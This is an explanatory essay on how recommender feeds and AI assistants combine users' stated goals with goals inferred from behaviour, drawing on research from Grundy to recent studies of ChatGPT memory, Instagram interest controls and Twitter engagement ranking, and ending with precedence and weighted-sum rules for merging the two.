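# Stated and inferred goals in AI products, and the interfaces for inspecting and correcting them

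## What stated and inferred goals are

Recommendation feeds, chat assistants and coding agents all adapt to the person using them. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a service such as Instagram chooses for each user. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT answers typed messages, and a coding agent writes and changes software on a user's instructions. Each needs to estimate what the person wants, and can use both what the person says and what the person does.

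A *stated goal* is something a user has told the product they want, by typing it, choosing a setting or confirming a suggestion. An *inferred goal* is one the product derives from clicks, watch time, past chats or other behaviour. Someone who types "more pottery videos" into a video app has stated a goal. If the same person finishes six videos about marathon running and the app starts serving more of them, the app is acting on an inferred goal. The *profile* is the stored record of both kinds of goal, and a *hybrid product*, such as Instagram or ChatGPT, acts on both together.

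The distinction is older than either of them. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) distinguished user models that the user builds explicitly from those the system infers from behaviour, and models of short-term, specific information from those of long-term, general information. Duration matters as much as origin, because many mistakes come from treating a momentary wish as a lasting one.

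### Goals, tastes, attributes and requests

A 58-year-old woman who likes detective stories wants to be able to read Italian by next summer, so she types "easy crime novels in Italian" into a bookshop's search box. Her age is a personal attribute, her liking for detective stories is a taste, and reading Italian by next summer is a goal, meaning a state of affairs she wants to bring about. Her search is a request that serves the goal without mentioning it. If the shop stores only "likes Italian crime fiction", that is roughly true, but the shop has no record of her goal and will keep offering crime novels when a grammar book would help her more.

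This kind of slip happens in real products. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved on 80 users. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the saved note read "User likes Nirvana." That is probably right, but the user had made a request, not stated a taste. Another had asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT saved this single request as a goal of improving his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

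Even researchers find the categories hard to separate. Dash and colleagues sorted the notes by the mental state each described, and classed 73% of those that described one as "desires". Their definition of a desire includes preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, so we can't tell from the figure how many of those notes recorded a goal in the sense used here and how many recorded a preference, such as liking a band.

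Feeds blur the line in a different way because they mostly store topics. An entry such as "pottery" still works as a small goal, because the feed treats it as an instruction to show this person more pottery. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Meta behind Instagram's Your Algorithm screen, which lists such entries for users to edit. Of the entries users rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without any personal interest, 29% reflected passing interests, and 21% reflected no personal interest at all. The system had often correctly identified what people watched but drawn the wrong conclusion about what they wanted.

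Some goals may not show up in behaviour at all. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, give the example of a recommender meant to help people change their habits. It has to predict which choices would help users become healthier or fitter, but their current choices reflect the habits they want to change.

### Borderline cases

The definitions look clean until one applies them to the things people do on a screen.

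A search query is easy to misclassify because it states a current goal but can also be used to infer later ones. Someone who types "symptoms of diabetes" has stated a wish to read about them now. Whether they want health videos next week is a guess, and if the product stores that guess, it is storing an inferred goal, even though the guess is based on the user's own words. Guo and colleagues use videos that people reached through Instagram's search as their benchmark for "stated intent", which is fair just after the search but becomes less so over time.

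Following an account also expresses a stated goal and can lead the product to infer another. The user is asking to see that account's posts. If the product concludes that the user wants more accounts of the same type, that is an inference, and it may be wrong because people sometimes follow a cousin out of politeness or a competitor out of caution.

A user who taps "not interested" states a refusal but has no way to say how far it reaches, so the product has to infer its scope. The user could mean this video, this creator, the whole subject, or "not the fourth one today". Guo and colleagues point out that reacting to a single item does not let the person see what lasting preference the system drew from it.

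Confirming a suggested goal reasonably counts as stating it, since this is often the easiest way for people to express a goal. But someone who taps "OK" without reading, just to close the box, hasn't told the product what they want. In Meta's system, an interest that a user has explicitly added or promoted outranks later inference until the user changes it, so one careless tap could outweigh a lot of contrary evidence.

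The definitions also fail for shared accounts, because "the user" assumes one person per account. If a father and his daughter use one login, an inference from their combined viewing may describe neither of them, and a goal that one of them typed will affect what the other sees.

In all these cases, whether a goal is stated or inferred depends on what the person meant to communicate. An act states a goal to the extent that the person does it to tell the product what they want, and anything the product concludes beyond that message is inferred. The same physical act can therefore state a goal in one case and not in another. Most people who scroll past a video are only scrolling, but someone who has learned that the feed measures viewing time may scroll past quickly to signal that they don't want similar videos. The product records the same half-second in both cases and cannot observe the intention,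 so the best its designers can do is make clear beforehand what a tap or a sentence will count as.

Chat makes the problem larger because everything in a chat arrives as words. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that had led to saved notes for terms such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found an explicit request in only 84 of 2,050 cases, about 4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a search for fixed phrases misses requests worded differently. Yet another language model, which compared the notes with each user's full history, rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased. Most of the notes therefore repeat what users said, but it was usually the system that decided these facts should shape future answers. Such a note is best treated as inferred, at least until the user confirms it.

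### Where goals enter a recommender

A large service has too many items to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so its recommender works in stages. It first uses quick, rough methods to retrieve a pool of candidates. It then predicts how likely the person is to react to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it, skipping it or watching to the end. Finally, it ranks the candidates and shows the highest-ranked first. A simple ranking rule multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight the company has chosen, then adds up the results. For example, if a like has a weight of 5 and a full viewing has a weight of 1, a video with a 10% chance of a like and a 40% chance of a full viewing scores (0.1 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.9.

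Inferred goals affect both retrieval, where the system finds items similar to those a person has viewed, and prediction, where it bases its estimates on past reactions. An inferred goal may be only a pattern of numbers that favours running videos, rather than a stored sentence such as "wants to take up running", so a person often cannot look it up.

Stated goals need their own path into a recommender system. In the system that Guo and colleagues describe, an interest the user types becomes a search query at the retrieval stage, so that matching videos enter the candidate pool. A typed interest may have no history behind it, and a prediction based on behaviour could easily score it low. The system therefore boosts it temporarily in the ranking and can reserve a few top positions for it. A separate step removes content that matches interests the user has rejected. The two kinds of evidence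 then begin to mix. When someone who asked for pottery videos reacts to them, those reactions join the ordinary record of behaviour, and the system starts to infer goals from them.

### Where goals enter an assistant

An AI product carries information from one conversation to the next by storing text and giving it to the language model again, because the model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Before each reply, software gives the model the company's standing instructions, any saved notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new message. *Memory* is the profile that a chat assistant or coding agent keeps between conversations in this way.

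Users state goals in the new message, in settings, and in notes they ask the product to save. The system also infers goals, some of which it saves as notes unprompted. It can infer others within a single reply, when the model's answer depends on an unwritten guess about the user, such as that they are a beginner or in a hurry. A person can read a saved note and judge whether it is true, which they can't do with a feed's numbers, but unwritten guesses don't appear in any list of saved notes.

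### Where the ideas came from

Grundy, a program Rich built in the 1970s, acted as a librarian and suggested novels. A new user typed a name and a few words of self-description. Certain words or facts, which Rich called triggers, activated stereotypes, or sets of predictions about a kind of person. The "sports person" stereotype rated liking for thrills at 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a confidence of 700 out of 1,000, and liking for romance at −5, with a confidence of 500. When stereotypes disagreed on a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by confidence. If one predicted 5 with a confidence of 700 and another −4 with a confidence of 300, the result would be (5 × 700 − 4 × 300) / 1,000, or 2.3. Grundy stored each value with its justifications, usually the stereotypes that had produced it. These justifications are an early form of *provenance*, the record of the words or actions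 behind an inference.

Rich printed a sample session in which a man described himself in thirteen words, one of them "jewish". From that word Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious questions, and it suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he declined, Grundy asked about its reasons for the choice one by one, starting with the least certain. He eventually answered that the relationship of man to God did not interest him, and Grundy corrected the wrong inference in his profile.

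Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They thought they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose with its user models (72%), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). Some of that gap may come from how the books were described, because Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to mention, while the random books came with random descriptions. Participants also didn't have to read the books.

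By the 1990s the argument was about whether software should guess people's goals at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out the two sides. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which users filtered with sliders. He argued that people who can predict what a system will do can take responsibility for the result. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, answered that the web was too big and changeable for sliders, and that its new users had too little training. They would have to delegate to software agents that learned their interests.

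Two of her own examples show that software can act on a user's behalf with or without guessing the user's goals. Letizia inferred goals by watching a person browse and extracting keywords from the pages, then looked ahead for links that might appeal. Kasbah worked from stated goals, selling second-hand goods on orders such as to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and take up to two months.

Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer to agreement than the title suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and named "understanding and control" as the real design problem. Shneiderman approvingly quoted Maes's principle "Make the user model available to the user" and complained that most work on agents ignored it. Maes had also limited her case to errors that do little harm, such as an unwanted web page, so it doesn't cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong file.

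Judy Kay, at the University of Sydney, worked on making user models available to users in practice. Grundy had kept its justifications mainly to settle conflicts between its own inferences, but Kay wanted users to have access to them. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper has picked out a story about a Flipper film. Jane should be able to find the entry about such films in her profile and see that it came from her own ratings and from films she had ordered elsewhere. Kay called this property scrutability and said the strongest reason for it was that users should be able to feel in control.

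It proved hard to deliver. *Tutor3*, a teaching system from the same university, asked students a few questions, including whether their goal was to learn the material or to revise it, and adapted each page to their answers. A link at the foot of the page opened an explanation that showed included text in green and excluded text in red. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a test with five people, three of whom needed help to find the link. One could not work out how to return to the profile and change it. In a field trial of an earlier version, 29% of 113 students explored the adaptation, and 27% of those, or about nine people, checked what the system had included or left out. Tutor3's profile held only the students' own answers, so these difficulties arose without any inference.

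### The two questions an audit asks

Anyone checking a hybrid product can start by asking what goals it attributes to the user and whether it acts on the user's corrections.

Guo and colleagues call a profile *legible* when people can read its entries and judge whether they are true, and a correction *consequential* when it measurably changes what the system does afterwards. A product can meet one standard without meeting the other. A list of interests may be legible, but editing it has no effect if the ranking software never uses it. A "not interested" button may permanently remove a subject from the feed without showing the person what the system had inferred about them, or what it has inferred since.

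## When what people say and what they do point to different goals

A man who has given up gambling tells his video app to stop showing him betting clips, but he taps on any that get through. A woman asks the same app for opera and never watches any. In each case the stated goal conflicts with the inferred one, and the app has to act on one of them whenever it chooses what to show. Most people would probably want it to follow the man's stated goal. They would be less sure about the woman, and if she skipped opera for six months, many would go by her behaviour. A rule that always favours stated goals or always favours inferred ones therefore looks wrong, though there is a serious argument for each.

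### The argument for behaviour

Economists call the wants that people show through their choices *revealed preferences*. The argument for relying on them goes like this:

1. People make far more choices than statements.
2. Choosing costs people something, if only time, while saying something costs almost nothing.
3. People bear costs for the things they value.
4. So when the two conflict, choices are the better guide to what a person wants.

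Records of users' choices are plentiful but can be lopsided. A small share of users and items often accounts for most engagement (clicks, likes, comments and viewing time), according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities. Position matters too. On a Bluesky feed of academic papers, the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on how near the top it appeared, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026).

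Engineers can correct for a post's position because they know where it appeared, but correcting for a feed's influence on the person is harder. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active users of X, formerly Twitter, to a curated or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the curated one engaged more and shifted towards conservative opinions. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. A likely reason, given in Digital Content Next's account of research on X, *algorithms alter political information flow on x feeds* (2026), is that the recommender has already changed whose posts a user regularly sees. If so, a person's clicks partly reflect what the feed showed them earlier.

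The claim that people sacrifice something when they act is weakest for acts that take little or no effort, such as letting the next video start. The natural reply is to give more weight to acts that take more effort, and platform staff at the workshop agreed that long comments, bookmarks and follows matter more for keeping users than quick reactions do. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that more users stayed in the long run.

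People can put effort into responding to posts they don't approve of, though. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. They then correlated each person's ranking of values with the values in the posts that person engaged with. The average correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, while for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post, but people often reply to argue. The figures are rough because only 149 participants supplied the labelled engagement data and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

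The remaining claim is that people make sacrifices for what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Someone who defends relying on behaviour can reasonably reply that the app should observe it for longer. Whether someone still uses the app next year is a more considered choice than whether they watch the next clip. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer adjustments for quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy"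 videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. Observing for longer therefore corrects some mistakes, but only for the average user and after months or years, and the app still has to decide what to show the gambler tonight.

### The argument for statements

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. People have authority over their own aims.
2. A considered statement corrects impulse.
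3. So when the two conflict, a considered statement is the better guide.

The obvious objection to treating people's answers as authoritative is that they change for trivial reasons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Several workshop participants had found that wording matters too, with large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

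Settings raise the same difficulty. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn hiding on themselves, while 35% left it on when Meta had turned it on for them. Counting untouched settings as statements of what people want would therefore give a figure nearly fifty times higher than counting only deliberate changes.

The best reply is that people can have authority over their aims without knowing themselves accurately. A man who says he has given up gambling is stating what he is trying to do, not predicting what he will tap. Only he can change that aim, and his later taps don't make his statement false, just as boarding the wrong train doesn't change where a traveller meant to go.

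This authority covers people's goals but not the means of reaching them, since people may know what they want and still misjudge which recommender would help them get it. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured each subject's attitude to risk in a laboratory experiment and used it to build personal recommendations. Subjects chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests, but they underestimated how much they would gain from having that algorithm.

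Many statements are made without thought, so they may not correct impulse. Someone may ask for opera only because they have just left a wonderful performance. Reflection isn't free of bias either, as the Twitter evidence below shows. A supporter of statements can accept all of this, since the argument covers only statements that someone has thought about. The product then has to find out which statements those are, perhaps by asking again on another day.

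### The gambler and the opera lover

The argument from behaviour doesn't work for the gambler. He has tapped on many clips and spent real time on them, but he asked the app to remove betting clips because he expected to tap on them. His taps are what anyone would predict from his request, so they aren't evidence against it. An app that learned from them would be treating the problem he described as a preference.

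Following his statement is also safer. If the app is wrong to follow it, he misses some clips that he could find by searching. If the app is wrong to follow his taps, it may help to bring on a relapse. His taps are still worth recording as a check on the filter, since each one shows that a betting clip got past it.

The opera lover's case is harder to interpret because she could be skipping opera for many reasons. She may like the idea of opera more than opera itself. She may have lost interest in March. Or the app may be offering her forty-minute recordings at bedtime when she would happily watch a three-minute aria with subtitles. People also skip most of what a feed shows them, so a skipped aria is weaker evidence than a tapped betting clip.

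The app should give her statement some weight, especially if she hopes to acquire a taste she doesn't yet have, but that doesn't justify filling half her feed with opera forever. Her behaviour can help the app decide which clips to try, how long they should be and how often to offer them. If several kinds fail, the app can ask whether she still wants opera at all. Little is at stake either way, so a question and a few wasted slots are acceptable.

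### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

More data about what a person does can't always settle which goal they have. Suppose a man opens a video app on ten evenings and each time picks stand-up comedy over a guitar lesson. He may like comedy and choose well, or he may want the lessons but choose badly when he is tired. Both explanations predict that he will pick comedy on all ten evenings and again on the eleventh.

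Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The resulting pattern of behaviour is a *policy* π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer R from it.

Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They prove it in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help identify the reward function.

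Scientists often deal with this kind of trouble by preferring the simplest explanation, and the paper's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't help here. Three very simple explanations fit the comedy viewer equally well:

- He wants nothing in particular and just behaves this way.
- He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of what he does and always makes a mistake.

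Each explanation is about as short as a bare description of the man's behaviour. A believable account is longer, because it includes that he enjoys comedy, also wants to learn the guitar, and gives in more easily after nine o'clock. Reversing both his wants and the planner that turns them into actions also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and adds almost nothing to the length. Looking for the simplest explanation therefore can't tell us whether he loves comedy or hates it and perversely picks it every time.

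Parts of this are less certain than the theorem, because the length of an explanation depends on the language used to write it, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language. They also argue, but don't prove, that believable explanations are more complex than the silly ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely work out each other's wants from behaviour and mostly agree. They infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Recommenders also rely on such assumptions. The crudest is that people want whatever they click. A common refinement is that people usually choose what they like best and make mistakes at random, which accounts for an occasional mistake but not for one that someone repeats every night.

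The theorem also applies to statements. Typing "I want guitar lessons" is something a person does, and treating it as evidence requires assuming that people generally mean what they type. That is much easier to believe than the assumption that nobody ever repeats a mistake.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a user into an impulsive System 1, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a System 2, which looks ahead. They explicitly make the normative assumption that System 2's preferences count as what the person really wants, and they work out what follows from it.

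The user sees items one after another. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, called the content's *moreishness*. If it does, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, or else loses interest for good. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item. Viewing any item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

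A visit therefore has two phases. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items the person gains v − W each time. After that they would like to leave, but system 1 holds them for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. The expected net value of a visit, S, and its expected length, T, are:

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 stays off the platform altogether. Some illustrative numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1, show how length and value can part ways:

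| Feed | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that saw visits grow from 10 items to 15 could not tell from their length whether the value to its users had risen by half or fallen to zero. If it only kept making the feed more moreish, engagement would climb until the visits were worth nothing, and then people would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case engagement always peaks when the value to the user is zero.

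This weakens the defence that relies on long-run behaviour. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so if people keep coming back, the visits aren't making them worse off but may not be doing them much good.

All of this can happen without greed. The platform in the model is meant to make its users happy, and it fails because it treats engagement as happiness. A browser plug-in built with good intentions to reorder the feed by the user's own clicks would have the same flaw.

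Platforms should not necessarily remove everything tempting, because tempting content can also be better content. If v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the other starting numbers stay the same, the user does best at p = 0.5, with a net value of 6 from 11 items. Past that point, net value falls while engagement keeps rising to between 18 and 19 items, where net value is again zero. A platform has to learn which kind of content it has, and the paper suggests that even a little information beyond engagement could help.

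The model treats the reflective self as the real one, which some people would dispute. It also assumes that users can predict how much a visit will be worth to them. It fits the gambler imperfectly, because the paper distinguishes moreishness from full addiction, in which past consumption changes how a person feels both when they consume more and when they don't.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

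In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to test whether people say they want something different from what engagement ranking gives them. Some took part more than once, and Pandey and Milli give a total of 1,730 sessions. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

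Users rated the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The ranking also picked tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. So people's behaviour favoured the engagement ranking, even though they said they wanted its political content less.

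The effects are modest, and some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy a political fight, so their answers may sound nobler than their real wishes. Still, on most topics, ranking by engagement did not work against what people said they wanted. The conflict was mostly in politics, where anger draws people in.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers and kept the ten that the person most wanted. This hypothetical feed was less angry and less partisan, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People seem to prefer their own side even after careful reflection. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided the extra exposure to the reader's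 own side.

Nobody used the reordered feed, so the study can't show how it would have affected engagement. The pool was also small, at twenty tweets, and Twitter had selected half of them for their expected engagement. A different pool might have let people choose civil tweets from political opponents. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some support for that. Young adults in that study built news feeds based on what they said they wanted. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did, but they contained a fair amount of news from across the political divide. This may be partly because many of the people interviewed were political independents.

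Epstein and colleagues found a wider gap on X in late 2024. Among 715 users, posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm was more likely to promote had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly. The researchers suspect that people reply angrily to posts they oppose and that X, which has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, then shows them more such posts. They haven't yet tested this in an experiment.

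Field experiments can show what happens when a feed relies less on engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which altered their feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between political camps, and the paper presents this as a gain made without sacrificing engagement. This suggests that platforms can change their rankings to some extent without losing engagement. It doesn't settle whether statements or behaviour better reflect each person's goals, because the reported outcome is political hostility.

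### Recommending what people ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closer to that question. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then used the answers to train one model to predict actual wants and another to predict ideal ones.

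The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Each reacted to 42 posts and then received one recommendation from ten unseen articles, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The central comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to pick tips on personal finance, while the "actual" model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

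| Outcome | "Actual" pick | "Ideal" pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "ideal" group would also have paid about a fifth more for the service. So on average, people in this group enjoyed their article less than the other group did, but felt that reading it had done them more good.

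This is mildly encouraging for the opera lover. Someone may skip what they asked for more often than the alternative and still be glad of it when they do watch. But everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The benefits were similar for willing and unwilling readers, but an app can't make her play an aria, and she won't benefit if she never does. The study also tested only one article per person, so it can't show whether people would tire of a month of articles meant to be good for them.

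The participants in the main experiment never told the system their ideals. The model guessed them from the participants' reactions to other posts, using patterns it had learned from people who had stated their ideals. The recommendations therefore relied on inferred goals, though of a better kind than the usual predicted clicks. A system can infer people's ideals from their behaviour if enough people have first been asked what their ideals are.

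### How rarely people say what they want

The main limit on asking people what they want is that few of them answer. Most platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users ever use the controls over ranking, such as "see less like this" or a choice of topics. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. A Facebook analysis from the same year found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find, but participation can still be low after an increase that large.

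Users rarely state their preferences, but the statements they do make are valuable. When Facebook used taps on the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, 3.3% more people called posts worth their time, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. This kind of feedback isn't always sincere, though, and some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to benefit their own account or a cause.

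Surveys about single posts avoid part of this problem, since the platform chooses at random whom to ask instead of waiting for the keenest users to respond. It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in answers. Even an accurate prediction is an inferred goal, and the platform has to rely on predictions for most users because they have never answered a survey.

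Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents and from platform staff describing private results, so outsiders can't check all of it. Most of it also predates controls that let people type what they want. People may use these controls more than older ones. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll et al., 2025) found that typed requests increased users' sense of control without reducing engagement. But the workshop participants doubted that people who won't press a button would type a request.

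### When each is the better guide

What people say is a better guide to their goals than what they do when the content is hard to resist, such as gambling or posts that stir political anger. Choices are the weakest evidence of what people want in these cases, and the Twitter results suggest that this is where statements and behavior differ. Statements are also the better guide to goals that involve changing a habit. A refusal deserves particular weight if ignoring it could do harm, and so does a recent, specific and considered statement.

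Behaviour is the better guide when every option already serves the goal. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a randomised trial with 7,750 students on Freadom, an English-learning app for Indian children. Personalised recommendations raised engagement by 60% in the section that used them and by 14% across the whole app. The trial didn't measure how much English the children learned, but a child who finishes more English stories is at least doing what the app is for. For the same reason, an app can learn from the opera lover's viewing whether she prefers Puccini to Wagner.

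AI products also have to rely mainly on behaviour for the many small matters that people never put into words, and when a statement is old, vague or the result of a default. Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. Reposts track people's values better than replies do, and a year of continued use is better evidence than an evening of scrolling, though people can keep returning to something that does them little good.

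When a person's clear statement and steady behaviour disagree, neither the ranking nor more data can establish which one the person would stand by. The app can ask the opera lover whether she wants shorter clips, less opera or none. It should be more cautious about asking the gambler whether he has changed his mind, because offering to bring back betting clips is itself a temptation.

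## Rules for combining statements with behaviour

Tom types "help me learn Spanish" into a video app. Over the next week, the app offers him a choice between a comedy clip and a Spanish lesson five times, and he picks the comedy four times. The app can't ask him what he wants on every visit, so its designers have to decide in advance how to combine his sentence with his taps. They can give the sentence priority, score each and add the scores, treat both as evidence about what he wants, use the sentence to limit what the app may do in response to his taps, or have the app ask him.

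### Precedence

*Precedence* is the rule that one kind of evidence, usually the user's statements, overrides the other whenever they conflict. Under precedence, Tom gets Spanish lessons however much comedy he watches. The rule suits the man who has given up gambling, because he asked the app to disregard his taps on betting clips. It is also easy to explain, and users who know it can predict what a request will do. Meta applies a version of it to interests that Instagram users add themselves.

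A rule that ranks statements above behaviour works badly for the woman who asked for opera and never watches any. Her single request would outrank six months of skipping opera until she remembered making it and withdrew it.

A rule that gives statements precedence over behaviour also needs a way to decide when the two conflict. A documentary about a bankrupt casino may or may not count as a betting clip, and a comedian who performs in Spanish may or may not count as help with learning the language. The app still has to infer what the user's words cover, even when statements take precedence over inferred goals.

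The rule also doesn't help when two statements conflict. If Tom types "just make me laugh tonight" on Friday, most people would follow that request for the evening without dropping his Spanish goal. Doing so requires another rule for which statements take priority, and for how long.

### Weighted sum

A weighted sum gives each item one score for predicted engagement and another for how well it fits the request, then adds them. CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues built for steering recommendations with typed requests, uses this formula:

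score(u, i, r) = E(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here u is the user, i is the item and r is the request. E is the ordinary engagement score, v predicts how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, and w is the weight on the request.

Suppose a comedy clip scores 0.8 on engagement and 0.1 on Tom's request, while a Spanish lesson scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the request score has weight w, their totals are 0.8 + 0.1w and 0.3 + 0.9w, so the lesson ranks higher when w exceeds 0.625. At a weight of 0.7, the lesson scores 0.93 and the comedy 0.87.

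The same weight works badly for the gambler. A betting clip with an engagement score of 0.95 and a match of 0 would total 0.95, ahead of a cookery clip with an engagement score of 0.2 and a match of 1, which would total 0.90. A higher weight would put the cookery clip first, but it would also fill the opera lover's feed with opera, because the same weight applies to everyone, however seriously they meant their requests.

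Platforms usually choose such weights by A/B testing, which compares results from random groups of users given different versions. A company that judges those tests by engagement alone will tend to choose a low weight, so typing a request will have very little effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

They also mention multiplying the scores instead of adding them. That would give the lesson 0.27, the comedy 0.08 and the betting clip 0, which suits both men. But if the software wrongly predicts that an item's match is 0, that item can never appear, however much the person would have liked it.

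Computing v is the hard part in practice. A language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but a large service would need billions of judgements for every sentence a user typed. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by *distillation*, training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. They started with MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. One language model wrote requests that MovieLens users might make, and another scored how well randomly chosen films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples.

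They then used the examples to train two models that produce *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. One model turns the user's request into a list, f(u, r), and the other turns a film into a list, g(i). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives an estimate of the language model's score:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

If the request's list were (0.9, 0.1) and the film's were (0.8, 0.3), the estimate would be 0.72 + 0.03, or 0.75. The service can compute the films' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one run of an embedding model and some quick arithmetic. This makes it practical to use the request when choosing which items enter the candidate pool. A language model that only reorders a short list can't find Tom a lesson if the list contains none.

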